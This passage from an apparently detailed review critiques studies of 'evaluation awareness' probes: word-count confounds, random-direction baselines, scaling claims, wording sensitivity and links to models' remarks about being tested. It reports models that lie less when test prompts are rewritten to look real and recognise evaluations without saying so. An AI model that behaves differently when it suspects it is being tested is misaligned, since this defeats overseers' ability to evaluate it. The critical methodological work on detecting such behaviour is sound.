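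The 0% is unsurprising for the two-cell probe, but for the four-cell probe it is probably the most awkward result in the paper. The four-cell probe supposedly learned to recognise tests whatever their layout, and it classified all the held-out MuTual turns correctly. Yet it missed all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are free-form tests from other sources and so come close to providing the check that the 80/20 split doesn't.

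Many of these harmful requests may well look like the work of a real malicious user, which would give the model little reason to see a test, although in Donnelly and colleagues' experiments another model sometimes remarked on being evaluated when it received HarmBench requests. The opening line of a dialogue gives the model even less reason to see a test, yet the probe was right every time on those. Together, the two results fit better with a probe that recognises MuTual than with one that recognises tests. Devbunova concludes more narrowly that these probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors.

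Comparing the studies properly would require building both kinds of probe on one model and running them on the same prompts. If layout explains the disagreement, both probes should flag the multiple-choice deception tests but not the plain harmful requests. Rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions would also help. If the probes then flagged many more of them, that would confirm that the original 0% had little to do with how the model interprets harmful requests.

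### Word counts on the SAD oversight set

The SAD oversight set doesn't vary purpose and layout independently, which helps to explain why Noël could separate its two halves with an AUROC of 0.993 using only the counts of 725 words. Shuffling the labels reduced the classifier's AUROC on held-out items to 0.515, so overfitting doesn't explain the high score. Keeping repeated texts out of the held-out items barely changed the result.

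The length and special-character baselines in the work of Nguyen and colleagues gave no hint of this, with AUROCs of only about 0.6. Noël found almost the same for length alone, 0.595. The reason is easiest to see by writing the word-count classifier's score as

s(x) = Σ β_w · n_w(x)

where n_w(x) is the number of times the word w occurs in prompt x and β_w is the weight of that word. Length in words is the special case in which every β_w equals 1. It can't count "choice" as evidence for a test and "write" as evidence against one, because both words add the same amount. "Which choice would you pick?" and "Write me a short poem?" both have five words and one question mark, so baselines for length and punctuation score them about the same, while the word-count classifier can separate them easily.

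Vocabulary also casts doubt on a claim by Nayan and colleagues that models represent testing in a format-invariant way. They trained a logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for SAD oversight items and got an AUROC of 0.996, about the same as Noël got with word counts. When they rewrote held-out items, the model's own accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. However, each rewrite added the same text to every item, such as an instruction to answer in a fixed format or a notice that the assistant is undergoing testing, and kept the words that distinguish the two classes. If the added text shifts every activation by roughly the same vector, the probe's scores all change by about the same amount, so their ranking, which determines AUROC, barely changes.

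### Scores from content-free directions

A word-count classifier has an advantage over most probes in this literature, because it learns from labelled SAD items while they learn from other prompts. Noël therefore ran a second check that keeps the probes' own procedure. Manek's directions are averages of aᵢ − bᵢ, the activation for the answer that affirms a test minus the activation for the answer that denies it. Noël's content-free version is

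d = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. With every sᵢ equal to +1, this is the original direction. The random signs remove the information about which answer affirmed a test, but the model, the questions, the averaging over tokens and the search for the best layer are all unchanged.

Noël applied this to four Qwen2.5 models in two prompt formats, because Manek's released code contains both formats with no record of which one produced the published numbers. Scores here are distances from an AUROC of 0.5. The average content-free score was between 70% and 116% of the published one:

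| Model | Published score | Content-free score, one format | Content-free score, other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.211 | 0.148 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

The 7B model's published score is below the content-free average in both formats. Noël counts a published score as distinguishable from a content-free one if it is at least two standard deviations higher. One of the four models passes in one format and two others pass in the other, but none passes in both.

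It may seem odd that a direction with no information about testing can do so well. For one layer, Noël explains it with a short calculation. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within a class. A random direction in a space of D dimensions picks up, on average, a squared gap of |δ|²/D between the classes and a variance of tr(Σ)/D within them, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. The D cancels, leaving

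d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

where d′ is the gap in standard deviations. If the classes differed along only one typical dimension, this ratio would be around 1/D. On the SAD oversight set, it is 100 to 1,000 times larger, so the two halves differ along a great many directions and a random one nearly always picks up some of the difference. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, ignoring the sign, and Noël observed 0.599. Picking the best of a few dozen layers then raises the score further.

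The average of 0.517 for Nguyen and colleagues' random directions hid this because it kept the sign, so scores above and below chance cancelled out. The classes in Heidari and colleagues' experiment were harder to separate, and even individual random directions did little better than chance.

None of this shows that the models don't represent testing, and Noël says the result is "not an emptiness claim". A model that recognised tests would have to do it from the text, so it could be using the same words that let a classifier predict the label. If even empty directions reach an AUROC of about 0.7, a direction that represented testing could get the same score. The SAD oversight set is too easy to classify for scores on it to distinguish the two cases. Noël found the same problem with refusal, where word counts separate harmful from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.993.

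### Rewriting tests to look like real use

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to make tests look more real, rather than checking what the probe responds to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven new versions of each of 371 role-playing prompts, in which the model being tested plays a character with a reason to lie. The researchers kept the version that scored as most deployment-like on Nguyen and colleagues' Simple Contrastive probe, or the original if no new version scored higher.

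The average probe score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, a reported gain of 30%. That percentage means little because the zero point of a probe score is arbitrary. If every score were 0.1 higher, the same change would be a gain of 11%. It is more informative to compare the change with the threshold of 0.103, since the average score moved about a third of the way to it. The share of prompts that the probe classified as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so almost three quarters were still classified as tests.

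Some of that gain comes from picking the highest-scoring of seven rewrites. The highest of seven random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so if rewriting only scattered the scores around their old values, a standard deviation of 0.013 would be enough to produce the whole increase. Xiong and colleagues ran a control with randomly altered sentences, and only 15.1% of those prompts passed the threshold. But they describe these alterations as unoptimised, so they apparently didn't pick the best of seven for the control. The average score of all seven rewrites would show the effect of rewriting alone.

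The researchers then gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models and had other language models sort the answers into honest, deceptive and refusal. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
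| gpt-oss-120b | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

Deceptive answers fell by about 25 points on average when the prompts looked real, and the drop was statistically significant in every model except gpt-oss-20b. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of evaluations and behave differently when a prompt looks real. The models lied more on the versions that looked like tests, which conflicts with the paper's description of benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds" on how trustworthy a model is.

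The published examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the rewriting turned role-play into a request for advice. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline, and the manager asks why. Claude 4.1 Opus answers in character and blames technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user says that they missed a deadline and asks what to tell their manager, and Claude advises them to be honest. Claude's original "lie" was a line for an invented character, but suggesting a lie in the rewritten version would help a person deceive a real manager. A model with no notion of being tested could reasonably respond differently to the two prompts.

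This was systematic, because the researchers instructed the rewriter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to put the scenario in the narrator's voice and end with a question such as "what should I say when ...?" They also asked for shorter, conversational text without labels or lists. The rewriting therefore changed the style, the fictional frame and the task at once, and the drop in deception could come from any of them. The researchers checked by hand that each rewrite kept the original intent, but a character can still intend to lie in a rewrite that changes the model's part in the lie.

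The classification adds to the problem because answers that discuss honesty instead of giving the manager an excuse count as refusals, and a request for advice invites such answers. Llama's refusals rose from 0 to 83. Xiong and colleagues take gpt-oss-20b's small change as a sign that it lacks evaluation awareness, but the model may just write the excuse whether it is playing the employee or advising one.

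They also report that the more a prompt's probe score rose, the more likely models were to switch from deceptive answers to honest ones or refusals. This is consistent with evaluation awareness, but a rewrite that removed the role-play more completely could also raise both the probe score and the honesty of the answer. The probe score comes from Llama's activations, so for the other five models it measures a property of the prompt as Llama processes it, not anything inside the model whose behaviour changed.

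Devbunova's method of crossing two properties would work here too. Each scenario would need four versions:

| | Labelled scenario and question | One conversational paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays the character | The original prompt | New |
| Model advises the user | New | The published rewrite |

If style makes the models more honest, deception should fall when the role-play is rewritten as one conversational paragraph, even though the model still plays the liar. If the change of task makes them more honest, deception should fall in the labelled version that asks for advice. Comparing probe scores across the same four versions would also show whether the probe responds to the labels and layout or to the role-play. Nobody has yet tested this with the content held constant.

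## Do probe scores depend on model size or on the wording of the training prompts?

Researchers choose the wording of both the prompts they train a probe on and the prompts they evaluate it on. This choice matters most when they use probes to compare models. So far, they have mainly compared models of different sizes, because if larger models recognised safety tests more readily, the tests would become less trustworthy as models grow.

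### A power law from 15 models

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* made this claim in September 2025. It covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from four families: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS. For each model, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction at every layer from the 203 questions that Nguyen and colleagues had used, then scored it on the SAD oversight set. The model's result is

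score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

which runs from 0 for guessing to 0.5 for perfect separation. The scores tended to rise with size, and Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law, which they say allows forecasts for larger models.

A power law has the form

score = c · N^α

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. The text gives no value for α and doesn't compare this curve with any other. The evidence is a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line. A power law also can't hold indefinitely for a score that stops at 0.5. If the score rose from 0.1 at 0.27 billion parameters to 0.3 at 70 billion, for example, α would be about 0.2 and the curve would reach 0.5 at roughly 930 billion parameters. A forecast for larger models than that would be impossible.

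The trend is also looser than the word "law" suggests. Noël reanalysed the released scores and found a correlation of 0.600 between them and model size, so size accounts for about 36% of the variation in scores between models. With 15 models, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.13 to 0.85. This is reasonable evidence of some upward trend in these models, but little evidence about its shape.

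Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis. They report that the smaller Qwen models had unusually high scores, scores in the family didn't rise with size, and the best-scoring layers came late in the network. They suspected contamination, meaning the models had seen benchmark material during training, and cited earlier reports of it in Qwen models. They had apparently planned to include Qwen, since the abstract in their forum post still describes a study of both the Qwen and Llama families.

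Contamination is a legitimate worry, but dropping a model family because its scores don't fit the trend makes the remaining trend look more regular than it is. Chaudhary and colleagues do report the excluded Qwen results in an appendix.

Chaudhary and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B with three different chat templates. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two. They take this as a reason to use each developer's own template, since an unfamiliar one might hide what the model represents. It also means that the text around a prompt can change the score considerably, even for the same model.

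### More sizes within each family

Manek tested the claim on his 11 models, which include the Qwen 2.5 family. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

| Family | AUROC at the best layer, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 0.711, 1.5B: 0.791, 3B: 0.792, 7B: 0.690, 14B: 0.754, 32B: 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.756, 9B: 0.660, 27B: 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.873, 3B: 0.694 |

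In Qwen 2.5, the score rises up to 3 billion parameters, drops from 0.792 to 0.690 at 7 billion, and then partly recovers. The drop is about three times its standard error, so the choice of the 400 items probably doesn't explain it. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of size is about −0.12, which is close to no trend. In Gemma 2, the score falls with each increase in size, and one of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B, has the best score overall.

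Manek concludes that the data don't support a universal power law, and that earlier work missed this because it sampled only one or two sizes per family. The first conclusion seems right for these models, but the explanation fits less well, because Chaudhary and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3, more than Manek tested in any family except Qwen.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that larger models have lower probe scores. The correlation between size and score is about −0.55 across all 11 models, but one unusual model can produce a trend in a sample this small. Most of the correlation comes from the high score of Llama 3.2 1B and the low score of Gemma 2 27B.

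### Thirty-six ways to word the same contrast

Noël asked what happens to the trend when a researcher changes only the wording of the training prompts. His main experiment uses four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and goes as follows:

1. Write six framing texts that present a task as a test. One describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring, and others mention a benchmark, a leaderboard or a certification.
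2. Write six framing texts that present a task as real use, such as a private chat, a request through a company's app or a step in an agent's longer job.
3. Put the same tasks, identical to the byte, inside each framing.
4. For each of the 36 combinations, subtract the mean activation under the deployment framing from the mean under the test framing. This gives 36 directions per layer in each model.
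5. Score every direction on the SAD oversight set, using the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.
6. For each combination, correlate the four models' scores with the logarithm of their size.

The correlations run from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Three of the combinations share the oversight framing and differ only in the deployment text:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
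|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request through an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

All three deployment texts tell the model that nobody is grading it, and a researcher could reasonably have picked any of them. The paper would have reported that awareness grows with model size if it had used the agent text, and that the smallest model is the most aware if it had used the chat text.

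The wide range of correlations could easily have arisen by chance, because each is based on only four points. If the four scores were random draws unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be about equally likely, and the extremes of 36 independent correlations would typically be near ±0.95. Noël acknowledges this problem and calculates that if the slopes were pure noise, then in 83% of experiments all six test framings would have positive slopes when paired with some deployment framings and negative slopes with others.

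His better evidence is that the slopes are repeatable. He randomly split the scoring items in half 20 times and calculated the slope for each combination on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. So the rising trend under the agent framing isn't due to a lucky choice of items, and it would probably appear again with similar ones.

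This doesn't show that there would be a rising trend with other models, because the same four models appear in both halves and a quirk of one of them would show up in both. For example, the 3B model has by far the highest score in the row for requests through an app. Perhaps that model responds unusually strongly to that text. If so, the slope would be stable but wouldn't be evidence of an effect of size.

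### How far apart the directions point

Because a score could change with wording even if all the directions were nearly the same, Noël compared the directions themselves, using ten models from four families. When he built a direction twice from the same pair of framings, with a different half of the tasks each time, the two versions had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees. They are much closer than two random directions would be, but they could still measure rather different things.

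Suppose that each direction is the sum of three parts,

v = c + tᵢ + dⱼ

where c is common to all 36 combinations, tᵢ is specific to test framing i, and dⱼ is specific to deployment framing j. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to the common part, 39.9% to the test framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If the parts are roughly at right angles to each other, these shares also give the cosine to expect between two directions:

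- no framing in common: about 0.27
- same test framing: 0.273 + 0.399, or about 0.67
- same deployment framing: 0.273 + 0.315, or about 0.59

Each combination has neither framing in common with 25 others, only the test framing in common with 5, and only the deployment framing in common with 5. The expected cosines therefore average 0.375, which agrees with the measured value.

The common part is the best candidate for a general representation of testing, since it doesn't depend on whether the text mentions a leaderboard or an oversight team. But it makes up only about a quarter of a typical direction, and it may contain other things that all six test framings share. The oversight text, for instance, reads like an official notice, while the chat text describes an ordinary person having an ordinary day.

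Carefully matching the training pairs, as Heidari and colleagues do, doesn't remove this problem. Noël matched the tasks exactly, and the directions still differed by 68 degrees on average, because matching the task doesn't remove the other meanings in the framing. The deployment texts about a private chat and those about an agent at work both convey "not a test", but they also convey their different settings.

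When Noël read only the last token instead of averaging activations over all tokens, the cosine between different framings was hardly any lower (0.3520), which suggests that the long framing texts do not dominate the result. However, the near-perfect agreement within a pair of framings does depend on his design. Both conditions use identical tasks, so the tasks largely cancel, and the direction from a single task has a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. On the questions Manek used, which vary in wording, the direction from a single item has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction.

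Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes with different training data on a single model, so model size can't explain the differences in their scores. The probes predicted when the model would write a marker that serves as a sign of evaluation awareness. Just before the model started reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, while four directions from contrastive pairs had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of those four reached 0.931 on BBH but fell below chance on WildChat, so a study with only one training set and one benchmark could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which ones it used.

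### Why more test items don't help

If the score of one model under one framing is unreliable, whether more data would help depends on where the variation comes from. Noël uses generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement that splits the variation in scores among its sources. In an exam, the sources might be the students, the questions and the examiners. Here they are the models, the framings and the items, along with their interactions.

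Differences between the models account for 0.8% of the variance in Noël's main experiment. The interaction between model and framing harms the comparison because it changes the models' ranking. In the table above, the 0.5B model comes last with the agent framing and first with the chat framing. A framing that raised every model's score by 0.05 would also add variance, but the ranking would stay the same. Across all 36 combinations, the rankings have a Kendall's W of 0.066, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. When Noël simulated experiments of the same shape in which the models really differed, the median W was 0.740.

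The reliability of a comparison with k framings and n blocks of items is

R = M / (M + F/k + I/n + E/(k·n))

M is the variance between the models' true average scores. F is the variance of the interaction between model and framing, I that of the interaction between model and items, and E is what remains. R lies between 0 and 1, and it is the share of the observed variation between models that reflects real differences in their averages. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80. (Noël writes R as Eρ².)

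Noël doesn't print the four components as plain numbers, but his results determine them up to a common factor. With one framing and unlimited items, R approaches 0.021. The formula then reduces to M/(M + F), so F is about 47 times M. With unlimited framings and the four item blocks of his experiment, R approaches 0.541. This time the formula reduces to M/(M + I/4), which makes I about 3.4 times M. Finally, R is 0.018 with one framing and one block, which leaves E at about 5 times M. Setting M to 1 gives:

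| Framings (k) | Item blocks (n) | M + F/k + I/n + E/(k·n) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 47 + 3.4 + 5 = 56.4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 47 + 0.34 + 0.5 = 48.8 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 + 4.7 + 3.4 + 0.5 = 9.6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 + 4.7 + 0.34 + 0.05 = 6.1 | 0.16 |

Using ten times as many framings divides the 47 by ten, while using ten times as many items leaves it unchanged and so barely affects the reliability.

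Items start to matter once there are many framings. To reach 0.80, the last three terms must add up to no more than a quarter of M. With four blocks, the item term alone is 3.4/4 = 0.85, which is too large, so no number of framings would be enough. With 30 blocks, 400 framings would give about 0.81, but nobody is likely to write that many for this purpose.

The more practical recommendation is about nine framings, which assumes that models differ as much as their published scores do. Manek's scores for the four models span 0.102, whereas Noël's averages over the 36 combinations span 0.023, so this assumption probably overstates the differences for Qwen2.5. But the formula gives ten framings for OLMo-2 models, where Noël measured the differences between models directly. Another calculation, which treats the two kinds of framing text separately, gives 56 test framings, so nine or ten is better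 seen as a minimum.

Results also depend on small details of the code. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. In an analysis that included these versions, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. During the project, a change in the invisible characters that end each line of a file reversed the sign of one of his main results.

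### Limits of the framing experiment

The main figures rest on four models from one family, which is very little for estimating how much models differ. Noël later repeated the experiment on two more families:

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | Reliability with one framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
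| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The 0.012 for Qwen2.5 differs from the 0.018 above because Noël recalculated it to make the three families comparable. The pattern holds in all three, since both signs occur and no reliability comes near 0.80. However, the model accounts for 16 times as large a share of the variance in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, so its effect in OLMo-2 is not negligible.

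Noël also gives too little weight to the share of positive correlations. If size had no effect, about half should be positive, but the share is five in six in OLMo-2 and two in three in Qwen3. The 36 combinations come from only 12 texts, so they aren't independent, but the results are compatible with a modest tendency for scores to rise with size, which an unlucky choice of framing can hide or reverse.

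Another limitation is that Noël wrote the framings himself. If they vary more than the ones researchers would normally use, they could exaggerate the effect of wording. He replies that the correlations in both earlier studies fall within his range, but this is a weak defence because the range covers almost everything between −1 and 1. The example texts are a better defence, since they all look like something a researcher might write.

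Noël's experiment shows that wording can reverse a trend, but it doesn't show that wording caused the conflict between the two studies, as he also claims. Manek built directions from the same 203 questions as Chaudhary and colleagues, so the wording of the questions can't explain why only one study found a rising trend. The system prompt or chat template may have differed, and Manek's released code contains two formats. But the studies also used different models, with only the Gemma and Llama families in common, and different generations of those. Noël points out that their slopes were never directly comparable.

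### What remains of the published trend

Noël tested whether the rising trend could come from picking each model's best layer. Larger models usually have more layers, so an uninformative probe has more chances to score well by luck. He estimated the score this luck would produce in each model and subtracted it. The estimate was 30% of the reported score in the median model, but it rose only slightly with size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

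Noël considers the claim to have survived at least this correction. A stricter check would compare each score with that of a content-free direction, which accounted for most of the published score in the Qwen models he tested. He didn't do this check, which would require running all 15 models again, including the 70B one. The correction also doesn't address the wording, since all 15 scores still come from one set of questions.

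The layer and item axes also seem to be swapped in the two released score files whose layer counts don't match the models. Reading the files as they are reproduces the published figure, while swapping the axes back doesn't, and the sign of the relationship with model size depends on which reading is right. Noël doesn't specify which of the two studies the files belong to. He has contacted both groups and takes no position on which order they intended. If the files are from the 15-model study, even the 0.561 is provisional until this is settled.

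Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family because its small models scored unusually high. If contamination had raised those scores, the small models should score high under any framing, because contamination is a property of the model. Under Noël's framings, they outscored the large models in exactly half of the 36 combinations. The unusually high scores could therefore come from the wording of the training prompts, but they could also come from contamination that only some probe directions pick up.

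### From format to context?

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, by Navraj Singh and Maheep Chaudhary, makes a different claim about size from the power-law paper, which one of them co-wrote a year earlier. The newer paper argues that small models recognise tests by their layout, while larger ones also reason about the purpose of a prompt. It covers Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Llama-3 8B, and the Mini and Medium versions of Phi-3.

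The main evidence is the models' own written explanations. Singh and Chaudhary used 200 prompts from the SAD oversight set, 100 GSM8K problems and 100 WildChat messages. They asked each model whether each prompt came from a test or from real use, and told it to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence" step by step. Llama-3.3-70B then sorted the explanations by their main reason, and its labels matched human labels 93% of the time.

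| Model | Artificial-looking content | Task format | Recognising a benchmark | Reasoning about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

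The last two columns add up to between 1.5% and 4.5% in the three smallest models and 37% in Phi-3 Medium. This total follows model size closely across three families.

The title describes the finding badly, though. Appeals to task format fall only from an average of 39% in the three smallest models to 31% in the two largest. Appeals to artificial-looking content, such as a made-up city called Exampleville, fall more, from 54% to 32%. Singh and Chaudhary count both as structural cues, but noticing that a name looks invented requires some attention to what the text means. Half of the increase comes from recognising a known benchmark, which is memory rather than an understanding of context.

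Explanations may also differ from what drives the answer, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge. A 1B model might mention formatting because that is the easiest thing to write about, whatever led to its verdict. They therefore tried to measure the influence of each token in the two Phi-3 models, using 300 prompts from another language model. Their method, integrated gradients, scales the token embeddings up from zero in 50 steps and tracks how the output responds. The influence of token i is

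Aᵢ = eᵢ · (1/50) Σ gᵢ(s)

where eᵢ is the token's embedding, gᵢ(s) is the gradient at step s, and the output is the model's preference for the answer "Evaluation" over "Deployment". In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens carry about 70% of the total influence, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

This shows that the larger model spreads its attention over more of the prompt, which isn't quite the same as using context. A single word such as "benchmark" could have most of the influence and still be a cue about purpose, while a layout with many brackets and labels would spread the influence over many tokens. The experiment also compares only two models, and the prompts feature only artificial content and task format, so it couldn't reveal much reliance on anything else.

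Singh and Chaudhary then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts to look like real use. The rewriting changed the verdict from test to deployment in 39% to 59.5% of cases, depending on the model. The average was 54% for the three smallest models and 42.5% for the other three. They had predicted higher rates for smaller models, but there were exceptions. For example, the rate was slightly lower for Gemma 3 1B than for the larger Phi-3 Medium. The rewrites also added realistic names and a reason for the request, so they changed the context as well as the format.

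The study includes probes as well, again built from the set of about 200 questions behind the power-law paper and scored on the SAD oversight set. Taking the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer gives these scores:

| Gemma 3 1B | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 3 4B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Phi-3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The scores rise with model size about as the power-law paper would predict. But they can't show whether a probe is detecting format or context, because it can get the same score from either. Noël's objection also applies in full, because the scores come from one set of questions, and another set might have ranked the six models differently. Nor is this much of an independent replication, since five of the six models come from families in the earlier study, which included the same three Gemma 3 models.

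The objection applies less to the table of reasons, which doesn't depend on a probe direction. The increase from under 5% to 37% is also much larger than the differences that changed order under Noël's framings. But all the explanations come from one instruction, which asks for "structural" evidence first. Perhaps small models follow this hint more literally than large ones, which would be an interaction between model and wording of the kind Noël found. The claim that larger models mention purpose and known benchmarks more often when asked this way looks sound, but the claim that they detect tests by different means needs more support.

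Repeating the experiment with six versions of the instruction would take 14,400 answers from fairly small models. Some versions should mention structure first, some purpose first, and some should ask only for a reason. If the three smallest models still gave purpose or a known benchmark as the reason in fewer than 5% of cases under every version, the hint in the original instruction couldn't explain the difference. If their figures rose towards those of the 12B model when the instruction mentioned purpose first, the apparent shift with size would largely be a difference in how models follow instructions.

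## Does a probe show that the model itself has recognised a test?

Most of these experiments label each prompt by its source or its framing text, not by what the model took it to be. To check whether a probe tracks recognition, researchers would need labels for what the model recognised on each prompt.

### Asking the model and counting its remarks

The simplest way to get such a label is to ask the model. Joe Needham and colleagues did this early on in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), where they showed frontier models transcripts from tests and from real use. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, the models told the two apart well above chance. But the question prompts the model to look for signs of a test, so its answer shows what it can work out, which may be more than it noticed during the original task.

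Counting spontaneous remarks avoids asking the model whether it is being tested, but misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked but brought the subject up unasked in only 2.3%, a gap of 43.2 percentage points. For Opus 4.5, the gap was only 1.5 points. Donnelly and colleagues take these figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the company's February 2026 report on the model's testing.

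Those 43 points may include both tests that Opus 4.6 recognised without saying so and tests that it recognised only because it was asked. A model that was simply more likely to answer "evaluation" would also have a higher detection rate, so the 45.5% should be compared with the share of ordinary conversations that Opus 4.6 calls evaluations.

Evaluators already act on models' spontaneous remarks about being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. If the next model had made fewer such remarks, the evaluator couldn't have told whether that model recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often.

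### Probe scores and remarks, prompt by prompt

If a probe detects a model's recognition that it is being tested, and models sometimes mention this recognition in their outputs, then prompts that score as more test-like should lead to more such mentions. Heidari and colleagues checked this on the six models in which their 16-pair direction had partly separated benchmark prompts from user prompts. They sampled three outputs for each of 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. GPT-5.4 rated how strongly each output showed awareness of being tested, from 0 for no awareness to 3 for a model that changes its answer because of the test.

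They compared the ratings with the probe scores at every layer using Spearman correlation and mutual information. Spearman correlation measures how consistently one rises or falls as the other rises. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. In all six models, the correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value and the mutual information below 0.04 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Reading the activation at the end of the model's response instead of the end of the prompt made little difference.

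These numbers look tiny, but they could hardly have been large, because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs got a rating of 0. Nearly all the other ratings were 1, so the rating is close to a yes-or-no label. For such a label, the correlation is

ρ = √3 · √(p(1 − p)) · (2A − 1)

where p is the share of outputs with a rating above 0, and A is the AUROC of the probe at predicting which outputs those are. A perfect probe has A = 1, which gives the highest possible correlation. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the ratings, which is also small when almost all of them are the same.

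| Model | Outputs rated above 0 | Highest possible correlation | Highest possible mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Nemotron, 49B | 0.17% | 0.07 | 0.01 |

For Nemotron, only 5 of the 3,000 outputs had a rating above 0, and a perfect probe would also have stayed below both 0.19 and 0.04. Heidari and colleagues respond to the objection that the remarks are rare by arguing that a direction behind them would give clearly nonzero values even if most ratings were zero. The reply is fair for the Qwen and Olmo models but not for Nemotron.

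The highest correlation, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, is not so weak on this scale. Only its size is given, so it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the relationship runs the wrong way. But random directions do nearly as well. Their best correlation in the same model was 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67.

The baseline is hard to beat because Heidari and colleagues use the highest value from ten random seeds, while the probe has only one value per layer. The probe beat this baseline in two of the six models, Qwen3-32B and Olmo3-7B. A probe no better than a random direction would beat all ten seeds in about one model in eleven, and in two or more of six models about 10% of the time. So there may be a weak relationship in those two models, but the evidence is thin.

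The quality of the ratings is a bigger problem than their rarity. A rating of 1 means "weak or ambiguous", and only 23 of the 18,000 outputs from the six models got a 2 or a 3. In one output rated 1, the model speaks for a sports team in a role-play, and a reporter asks whether it is sure. The model reasons that the reporters are "probably skeptical or testing my confidence". This is about the reporter in the scene, not an evaluation of the model, so a probe for evaluation awareness shouldn't predict remarks like it.

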